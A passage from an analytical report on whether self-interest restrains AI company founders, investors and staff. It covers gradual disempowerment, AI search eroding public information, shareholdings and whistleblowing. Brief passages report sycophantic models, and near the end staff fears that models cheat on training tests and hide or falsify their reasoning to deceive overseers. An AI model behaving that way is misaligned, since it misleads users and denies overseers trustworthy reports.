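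If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If each used to supply half the progress, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double.

Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times as much work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then settles on about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

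### When would staff lose their leverage?

For now, this may give researchers more leverage, since a company loses more when someone so productive leaves. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back in charge within days. The threat would be much weaker if AI could continue the research without them.

That could happen soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. People might still be useful alongside the AI then, but they could no longer stop the research by leaving. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over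 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Some staff already feel less needed. One Anthropic employee said they can't help thinking that "nothing I do matters" on days when everything works, but that when everything breaks, they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing.

AI company staff may therefore lose their leverage before most other workers do. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code at a time when most American businesses weren't using AI at all. This order is the most hopeful one for the shared-fate argument, because staff would notice their influence shrinking while they could still refuse to help. But many of them also own shares, which could rise in value as AI made their work unnecessary.

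### Could executives and owners keep control?

An executive loses influence when they can no longer tell whether the AI's advice is good. If following it usually works, an executive who insists on understanding every decision will fall behind one who doesn't.

The law offers executives some protection. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human, but the law can't ensure that those directors understand what they approve.

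*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) proposes a new kind of company that people would own and AI would run. Courts could then trace an AI system's actions to a human owner, making it easier to hold someone responsible for harm. But owners could also do without human executives. Under such a law, owners would probably keep their influence longer than executives, as they do in the table.

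Owners' legal rights might not protect their influence forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after losing their influence, though. AI founders are also more like the entrepreneurs than the landowners, at least until someone or something overtakes them.

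### Could developers lose control early?

A government could take over AI companies while voters still had plenty of influence, perhaps during a war or after a serious accident. If it put its own officials in charge, executives would lose control before most workers lost their jobs, although shareholders might receive compensation.

Developers who expected this would have an early reason to worry, but only about the government. They might lobby harder or hurry to become too important for the government to disrupt, but neither would do much to protect anyone else's influence.

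The public could also turn on developers early. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the forces that make disempowerment worse and leaving out people's ability to notice what is happening, organise and fight back. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

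This is a fair objection to any tidy sequence, including the one in the table. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't. This seems more likely for a company with many rivals than for a large country that can regulate its own market. If Jedlička is right, developers might face taxes, bans or violence quite early, and would have a selfish reason to avoid provoking the public.

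### What if owners lose last?

If owners lose their influence last, they profit during the years when people could still reverse the process. Suppose most workers lose their leverage in 2030, reversal becomes impossible in 2035, and owners lose control in 2045. An owner who acted only after losing control would be ten years too late.

The loss of influence gets harder to reverse because people adapt to each stage. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. A law firm that stopped training junior lawyers would eventually have no senior ones to take the work back. Governments that relied on AI companies for revenue would also find it harder to restrain them.

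The sooner the last stage comes, the more a far-sighted owner should fear it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimates a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks most of that risk falls in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. On that timetable, most of today's founders could expect to live long enough to be affected, but if the process took a century, they would die before it finished.

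### Would owners see it coming?

Tom Davidson, whose work on coups appears above, finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of AI companies could lose their power if AI remained aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he writes that they could ask honest AI systems where competition was leading. Cooperation would also be easier because there would be few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly. He also thinks a gradual danger leaves time to understand it and respond.

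One of the paper's co-authors replied that leaders might fail to cooperate because they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. Some might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they were rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI took over afterwards. Their rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

Anthropic can see the danger years ahead but is still building AI. It accepts in its essay that slowing down would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare, and it expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warns that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

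Owners might also avoid asking for honest advice, even if AI could warn them. When Davidson tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and companies that sell them what they want.

### Would voters still have the last word?

Voters could use the law to protect themselves even if their work became worthless. Davidson points out that if AI systems earned wages, governments could take more than half of that income in tax and give it to people.

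Kulveit answered that legal power doesn't always remain real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has very little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. A reader objected that English kings didn't just drift into this position, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The objection suggests that people with power notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it, although both of those kings failed.

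Voters have a better chance if they act while the state still needs them than if they rely on redistribution later. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a person who lives on state payments has nothing to fall back on if the payments stop. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state, and that many people would own capital and so wouldn't need the payments. That would help people with substantial investments much more than those who have only their wages.

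### Would aligned AI protect its owners?

Davidson mainly objects that AI that serves its owners faithfully has no reason to displace them. He can imagine everyone losing power despite aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. A company's AI might serve the company as an institution, and a government's AI might serve the state, while the people nominally in charge approved whatever the AI recommended. If the government's AI served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

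A founder who controls most of the votes in a company could probably do that, but someone whose pension fund owns a few of its shares could not. Davidson thinks economic power would become highly concentrated, and he finds the thesis much more convincing in the version where most people lose their influence while the few who own capital and control AI keep theirs.

If he is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely to leave everyone powerless, but the shared-fate argument does even less to prevent it. A founder who expected to keep control to the end would have an exposure ratio near 0, or a negative one if the founder gained the influence other people lost.

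## Do AI companies profit while public information gets worse?

People can resist a loss of influence only if they find out about it in time, which requires reliable public information. AI could damage that information in at least four ways, and AI companies earn money from the first three.

| What happens | Who gains | Who loses | Why it is hard to divide the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers questions, so readers don't visit the sources | Search and chatbot companies, and users who save time | Publishers, Wikipedia, and later readers | A visit that never happened leaves no record |
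| Cheap synthetic text and video crowd out careful work | Sellers of AI tools, content farms, advertising networks | Writers, and readers who have to sort through it all | Text rarely shows which model produced it |
| Companies tune products to hold attention or agree with users | The company whose users come back | Users and the people they deal with | People form beliefs from many sources at once |
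| Propagandists use AI | Propagandists and whoever pays them | Voters, honest news outlets, the people they smear | Campaigns mix several AI tools with human work |

When nobody can afford to write an article, the people who would have read it don't know that they are victims, unlike someone who finds a sexual image made of them without consent.

### Answers without visits

Google places summaries called AI Overviews at the top of many search results. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the summaries from one randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for another. A third group, sent to Google's AI chat instead, lost too many participants to support firm conclusions. About 42 per cent of searches triggered a summary. For every 100 of those searches, people clicked through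 to ordinary websites 61 times when the extension hid the summary and 38 times when it didn't. Agarwal and Sen later put the fall at 39.8 per cent.

People clicked on adverts in the search results equally often with or without summaries. If a website earns 2 cents from each visit, 1,000 summaries cost websites $4.60 and cost Google nothing. Users who saw summaries found searching no easier or more satisfying, although a survey could miss a few seconds saved on each search.

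Wikipedia seems to have lost much less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English articles with the German or French versions of the same articles. Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025, so the German and French versions indicate what would have happened without them. English articles lost about 5 per cent of their visits from search engines, or roughly 100 million a month. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, and if the whole loss came from them, their visits fell by 12 to 14 per cent. Google disputes the study's measure of visits, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

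The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. It found the decline after an apparent surge of readers in Brazil turned out to be mostly bots, Gizmodo reported. The foundation fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors (404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*). Bots viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. AI companies run some of these bots, and Wikipedia pays for the servers that supply the pages.

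Chatbots send people to other websites even less often than Google does. In American browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google searches (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*). The comparison is slightly unfair because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't require another site, such as writing a cover letter.

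Business Insider's case shows how hard it is to tell why a publisher lost readers. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, its visits from search fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21 per cent of its staff. But that period began seven months before ChatGPT's release and two years before AI Overviews. Some readers may have gone to chatbots, some to Google's summaries and some to video apps, and the publisher can't ask them where they went.

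### Are the answers any good?

Losing the original sources would matter less if the summaries were just as reliable. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches over 40 days and checked 98,020 claims against the pages the summaries cited. The cited pages contradicted 4.1 per cent of the claims and did not mention another 7 per cent. These rates aren't disastrous, but few readers will catch the errors. In the browsing data from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a cited source in only about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that citations also make people trust AI answers more.

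Studies disagree about the quality of the sources that AI answers cite. *The Rise of AI Search* compared 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers were less varied than ordinary results and cited fewer highly credible sources. Xu and colleagues found the cited sites more credible than the ordinary results shown beside them. They used later data, only from the United States, and a finer measure of credibility, so Google may have improved or the two studies may have measured different things.

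AI search can also help a publisher. *The Washington Post* showed AI answers above the normal results to a randomly chosen group of readers who searched its website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of this trial covering 37,561 readers, concludes that AI search spread readers' attention across more of the news and increased the amount they read in common. The *Post* had much more reason than Google does to design a tool that leads people to its articles, because it had paid for them.

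### Synthetic text and agreeable chatbots

The search-marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of the newest ones, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The share had stopped growing by mid-2024. Graphite also found that people had written about 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's results. Most AI-written articles may therefore have few readers, and the damage so far is probably smaller than the volume suggests. Detectors make mistakes, though, and can easily miss AI text that a person has edited.

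Companies can also make information worse by giving people what they like. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that AI again, so a company that makes its AI less flattering may lose customers to competitors.

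In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become extremely flattering. Users were posting examples online, which made the fault embarrassing. Milder flattery might have gone unnoticed and kept people coming back.

AI can change political opinions too. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. But persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In an earlier experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, talking to an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. AI's effect on public belief therefore depends heavily on what its developers train it to do.

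### Two influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

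The Russians ran a supposed research centre in Latin America under an invented director called Mia Clark. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian campaign invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, but many of the articles drew few comments or reactions on social media.

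These ratings measure whether a campaign reached the news media or provoked an official response, not whether it changed anyone's mind. A denial may mean only that officials were worried. OpenAI's reports may also miss some campaigns, because the company can see only those that use its own products. A propagandist using an open model wouldn't appear in them.

OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists produce and translate material, but did not help them get it in front of people in a believable way. The 2026 campaigns got round this by using real news outlets and real employees. The research centre's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and they produced much of its published material themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). It would be very hard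 to determine how much of the resulting harm ChatGPT caused.

OpenAI earns almost nothing from such customers and has good reason to ban them. It has also been a target itself. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin that attacked American data centres, and a connected network of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

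### The Cognitive Debt model

Bad information does less damage when many people can recognise it. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents an economic model in which people gradually lose that ability by relying on AI, even though each has good reason to do so.

Each person in the model has a stock of skill, which is what they can work out and check without AI. They also have a stock of "cognitive debt", which is work they have produced with AI but could not reproduce or correct alone. Handing more work to AI raises their output today, but it adds to their debt and reduces the practice that maintains their skill. In Meng's simulation, unused skill fades by 4 per cent per period while debt grows by 10 per cent. If someone stopped practising altogether, their ratio of debt to skill would rise by about 15 per cent per period and double in about five periods, even if they took on no new debt.

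People would restrain themselves if they bore all the costs, but three of the costs fall partly on others:

- When many people depend on the same AI, its mistakes hit all of them at once.
- Everyone benefits from living among people who can spot errors, so one person's lost skill leaves the rest less protected.
- Each person who produces more with AI raises the standard that others have to meet, which pushes them to use it too.

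People in the model judge the danger by how often AI has recently failed. After a period without failures, they feel safer and rely on AI more, while the real danger grows. When a failure comes, someone with a deadline may use even more AI to repair the damage. The model doesn't include AI companies, but a company supplying the AI would then sell more because its product had failed. Meng recommends a tax on AI use that rises as society's debt grows relative to its skill.

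These results are theoretical, and Meng calls the size of the effect an open question. They depend on debt growing faster than skill fades, and on people misreading quiet periods. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how the danger built up might not relax. The model also leaves out most of the ways AI could teach people. Its least convincing assumption is that AI gets worse as people use it more, since use and quality have both risen quickly in recent years.

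There is some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before and after they began using it to find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before and 22 per cent after. The study wasn't randomised and covered only 19 doctors, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

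### Would AI companies ruin their own training data?

AI companies need public text to train their models, which ought to give them a selfish reason to protect it. The most dramatic version of this argument appeals to *model collapse*, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models.

If 1 per cent of the texts on a subject mention a rare fact and a model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 mentions it. If none does, a second model trained only on the first one's output can't recover the fact, and it will lose others in the same way. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by repeatedly training a small language model on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

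But they threw away most or all of the human text at each step, which no sensible company would do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it prevents the collapse. In their simplest mathematical case, replacing the data every time makes the error ten times as large after ten generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its original size.

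Researchers still disagree about milder damage. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues calculated that even a small share of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the more pessimistic predictions depend on conditions that don't match how companies train models. Developers now make synthetic data on purpose and filter out the bad examples. Microsoft used mostly synthetic data to train its Phi-4 model in 2024. Sudden collapse looks unlikely for a careful company, but a slow loss of rare facts and unusual views is harder to rule out or notice.

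Old archives don't cover current events, so AI companies also need new reporting, which they can license fairly cheaply. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the revenue OpenAI expected in 2025. Agarwal and Sen warn that large publishers can negotiate such deals but small ones lack the bargaining power. A local newspaper might close without noticeably affecting any AI company's models.

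Even when AI companies need a source, each would rather someone else paid for it. Suppose a piece of reporting costs $1 and is worth 60 cents to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $3, so they should pay for it, but none will pay alone. An exclusive licence wouldn't fully solve this, because copyright protects a journalist's words but not the facts.

### What money can't replace

Developers could lose customers if people stop believing what AI tells them, but a person who learns something false from an AI summary may blame the newspaper it cites, or never find out that it was false.

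The people who run AI companies can avoid almost all bad information in their private lives by paying analysts, doctors and lawyers to tell them what is true. But they still live under governments that misinformed voters help to choose. Such a government might start a war, mishandle an epidemic or ruin the economy that their companies depend on. It might also be easier to lobby, and voters who don't understand what AI companies are doing will find it harder to regulate them. A founder could therefore gain from public ignorance for years before suffering from it.

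## Do founders, investors and staff stand to lose the same things?

An AI company's founders, investors and staff wouldn't all lose the same things in a catastrophe. If a disaster ruined the company, a founder might still have a billion dollars, a pension fund might lose 2 per cent of its value, and a new engineer might struggle to pay the rent. The shared-fate argument can therefore hold for one of them and fail for another. The argument matters most when applied to the people who decide whether to release a model.

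| Group | Gain from success | Loss in a catastrophe | Buffers | Say over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Billions of dollars, fame and power | Health, reputation, much of a fortune | Other wealth, guards, sometimes a shelter | The most, with the board |
| Outside investors | A share of the profits, with no ceiling | Health; no more money than they invested | Other investments | Little, unless the company needs their money or computers |
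| Senior researchers | Millions of dollars and scientific standing | Health, savings held in shares | Skills that rival companies want | They can warn, refuse or leave |
| Ordinary staff | A salary and perhaps a house | Health, job, shares they have not yet earned | Few | Hardly any, unless many act together |

### Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic?

When OpenAI finished reorganising in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, held 26 per cent of it and Microsoft held 27 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Capital Brief reported that current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI has since raised another $122 billion, which will have reduced the earlier owners' percentages.

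Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a court in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company (AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026)). Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no OpenAI shares. But OpenAI shares don't account for everything either man could gain from AI. Brockman also has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*.

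Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It sold the shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Each of its seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026), worth about $20 billion at that price.

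Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 (Revell 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Each co-founder's holding therefore lost about $3.5 billion in a few hours but was still worth $23 billion.

### How staff earn and sell their shares

AI companies pay staff partly in shares. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Shares usually *vest*, or become the employee's own, over about four years, and people who leave early lose any that have not vested.

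Employees of a private company generally can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. OpenAI's staff sold about $1.5 billion of shares in 2024. They sold another $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion (Reuters' *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale to SoftBank, others* (2025)). In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI had confidentially filed in June to go public but had not settled on a date, according to Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026).

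Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff sold fewer shares than investors reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界 suggests that some staff expected a higher price after the listing. Even after a listing, companies usually make employees wait up to six months before they can sell freely.

Selling shares reduces what an employee can lose if the company later causes a disaster. An engineer who has already sold $3 million of shares keeps that money, while one who still holds shares could lose their full value.

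Some start-ups pay staff in options instead, which can reward recklessness. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Suppose the share price and the fixed price are both $50. A careful plan would raise the share price to $60, making the option worth $10. A reckless plan has an even chance of raising the share price to $100 or reducing it to zero. The average share price would then be $50, so shareholders should prefer the careful plan. But the option would be worth $25 on average, because its holder can decline to buy a worthless share.

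### A founder, a researcher and a recent hire

Suppose three people at one company are waiting for it to release a new model. The founder has $20 billion in shares and $1 billion elsewhere. The researcher has $4 million in vested but unsold shares and $300,000 in savings. The recent hire has $30,000 in savings and is one year into a four-year award of $1.2 million, of which $300,000 has vested.

| What happens | Founder | Researcher | Recent hire |
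|---|---|---|---|
| The release succeeds and the shares rise by half | Gains $10 billion | Gains $2 million | Gains $150,000, and $450,000 more by staying |
| The release causes a disaster and the shares become worthless | Has $1 billion left | Has $300,000 left | Has $30,000 left |
| How long that would last at $100,000 a year | 10,000 years | 3 years | Under 4 months |
| AI replaces most staff and the shares double | Gains $20 billion | Gains $4 million, loses a job | Gains $300,000, loses a job and the unvested shares |

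If founders, investors and staff cared only about the value of their shares, they would all accept the same risk. Each could gain half of what they own or lose all of it, so by the formula used throughout this report, each would accept up to a 33 per cent chance of loss. A bigger holding wouldn't make anyone more careful, because it increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

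How much a gain or loss matters to the founder and the researcher depends on their other wealth. The founder could lose 95 per cent of everything and still be rich, so the fear of poverty is no restraint. But another $10 billion wouldn't buy the founder much either, so the remaining motives are ambition, reputation and the fear of death. Money matters more to the researcher, who could retire early after a good release but would lose years of earnings after a disastrous one.

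The bottom row of the table shows how far their interests can diverge. If AI replaced most of the staff, which may happen quite early, the founder's exposure ratio would be strongly negative. The hire would gain $300,000 but lose a salary and unvested shares worth $1.8 million at the new price.

A fast pandemic could also kill founders, investors and staff, though only founders are likely to have a remote ranch where they could shelter. But founders are also the ones an angry public would recognise, which could put them at greater risk of attack.

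### Investors can lose only what they put in

Shareholders have *limited liability*, which means they don't have to pay the company's debts. If an AI company couldn't pay for all the harm it had caused, the victims couldn't collect the rest from its shareholders. They could sue an investor for something it had done itself, but not just for owning shares.

Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI by the time of the restructuring, when its stake was worth about $135 billion. Microsoft was worth over $4 trillion, so if OpenAI had failed completely, Microsoft would have lost at most about 3.4 per cent of its value on the shares. It might have lost more from the damage to its own AI business.

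Early investors can accept enormous risks because their gains may be much larger than their losses. Suppose someone invests $1 million and could make a profit of $99 million. If they considered only money, they would accept up to a 99 per cent chance of losing the investment. Start-up investors expect most of the companies they fund to fail, and if one fails because it caused a catastrophe, they lose no more than if nobody had wanted its product. OpenAI used to limit its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. It removed the limits in 2025, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, which increased the possible gain without increasing the possible loss.

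Spreading money over many investments protects investors further. If an accident ruins one AI company, its customers may go to a rival that the same investor owns. The investor might also own a security firm that sells more after an attack.

But diversification can also make an investor more careful than a founder. Suppose an index fund owns 1 per cent of every listed company. One of them, an AI company, skips a safety test and becomes $50 billion more valuable, but the resulting cyberattacks cost other listed companies $200 billion. The fund gains $0.5 billion on the AI company and loses $2 billion on the others. A founder whose only asset is 1 per cent of the AI company gains $0.5 billion and loses nothing. The fund therefore has a selfish reason to want the test, but only if the costs fall on companies it owns rather than on public hospitals or people's wages.

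Revell reports that index funds and Americans' workplace pensions could soon include Anthropic. Many ordinary workers would then own a stake in the company, but one too small to make up for losing a job. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that held 2 per cent of its money in Anthropic would gain $2,000 if the shares doubled, about two weeks' pay for someone earning $50,000 a year.

### Who has the votes?

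Shareholders choose directors, who supervise the executives who release models. In most companies, people with more shares have more votes, but Anthropic has separated voting power from share ownership.

Its co-founders jointly control a special share that has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still control its votes. If most of them can't agree, the special share follows the votes of the public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three co-founders remain in the arrangement for 90 days.

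Investors who bought shares on the stock exchange together hold the other 49.9 per cent of the votes. Anthropic warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but they have influence because Anthropic needs their computers.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, chooses most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they should be less tempted by a profitable but dangerous release than anyone else in the company. But the AI commentator Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees seem to have been chosen more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

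Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. This gives them more say than most employees get. But if the founders wanted to go ahead and the trust wanted to hold back, most of the employees breaking the tie would own shares and so have money at stake.

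The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes. At the first day's closing price, that would leave each with about $4.7 billion. They would then lose less if the company failed but have as much control as before.

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says that the Foundation's safety committee can supposedly halt a release, and that directors can't consider shareholders' financial interests in such decisions. The group says these rules faced their biggest test nine months after the restructuring, around the time of the Hugging Face break-in.

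Transformer points out that the Foundation and the company have almost identical boards. They also share a financial interest. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's chairman (Taylor, 2025), says the Foundation will have more to spend the more the company succeeds. The Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion, partly for curing diseases. A director with no shares could still hesitate to stop a release that might pay for a cure.

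### When OpenAI tied shares to silence

Vested shares should make it easier to speak out, because an employee who leaves can keep them. The researcher in the example could resign and keep $4 million in shares, while the recent hire would give up $900,000. But in 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had claimed the power to take vested shares too.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. Vox reported in May that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise. If they refused, they could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. *The New York Times* put their value at about $1.7 million.

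Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the terms. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. It also found that OpenAI could exclude former employees from share sales. An excluded employee would still own the shares but might be unable to sell them.

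OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the first report and told former employees that it would not enforce their promises or cancel their vested shares. In June 2024 it said they could take part in share sales on the same terms as current employees. That change seems to have lasted, since the August 2026 sale included former staff. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism, and said it would not enforce them.

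California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or through certain internal channels. It wouldn't necessarily protect a programmer in another department who called a journalist.

Employees can also have a financial reason to keep quiet even when no contract requires it. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million in company shares, and a public warning from them would lower the share price by 10 per cent, costing them $400,000. Financially, speaking out is worthwhile only if it takes more than ten percentage points off the chance that the shares become worthless, and one person's warning rarely makes that much difference. The researcher might still speak out from fear or conscience.

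### Do staff restrain their bosses?

Employees showed their power most clearly in November 2023, when they threatened to leave OpenAI. But they used that power to reverse Altman's dismissal by a board that had a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission before profit. Investors led by Thrive Capital were then preparing to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. This gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, though money may not have been their main motive, since the board hardly explained its decision and many employees trusted him.

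On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, even though that could have reduced the value of their own shares. Anthropic had listed its shares five days earlier, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same.

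The employees' fears were specific. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and the models are getting better at cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide it or write a misleading version. One researcher told Mills that once models are smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

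Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees at leading AI companies said their executives no longer appreciated how serious the dangers were. One would expect these concerns if executives had more to gain and less to fear than their staff.

It isn't strong evidence for that explanation, though. The staff may simply know more about the models, and some executives have expressed similar worries in public. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Amodei has called for a slower pace. We also can't tell from two dozen anonymous sources how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees.

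OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this was due to pressure from staff.

One compromise employees have discussed is keeping the strongest models inside the companies. But staff would still work alongside the models every day, and a few executives would have exclusive access that could help with a coup. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

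Anthropic's listing may change how its staff behave. Researchers who sell their shares will be able to resign in protest without lowering the value of their savings. They will also have less money at risk if they stay and help release something dangerous.

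## Can concern for others restrain developers where self-interest does not?

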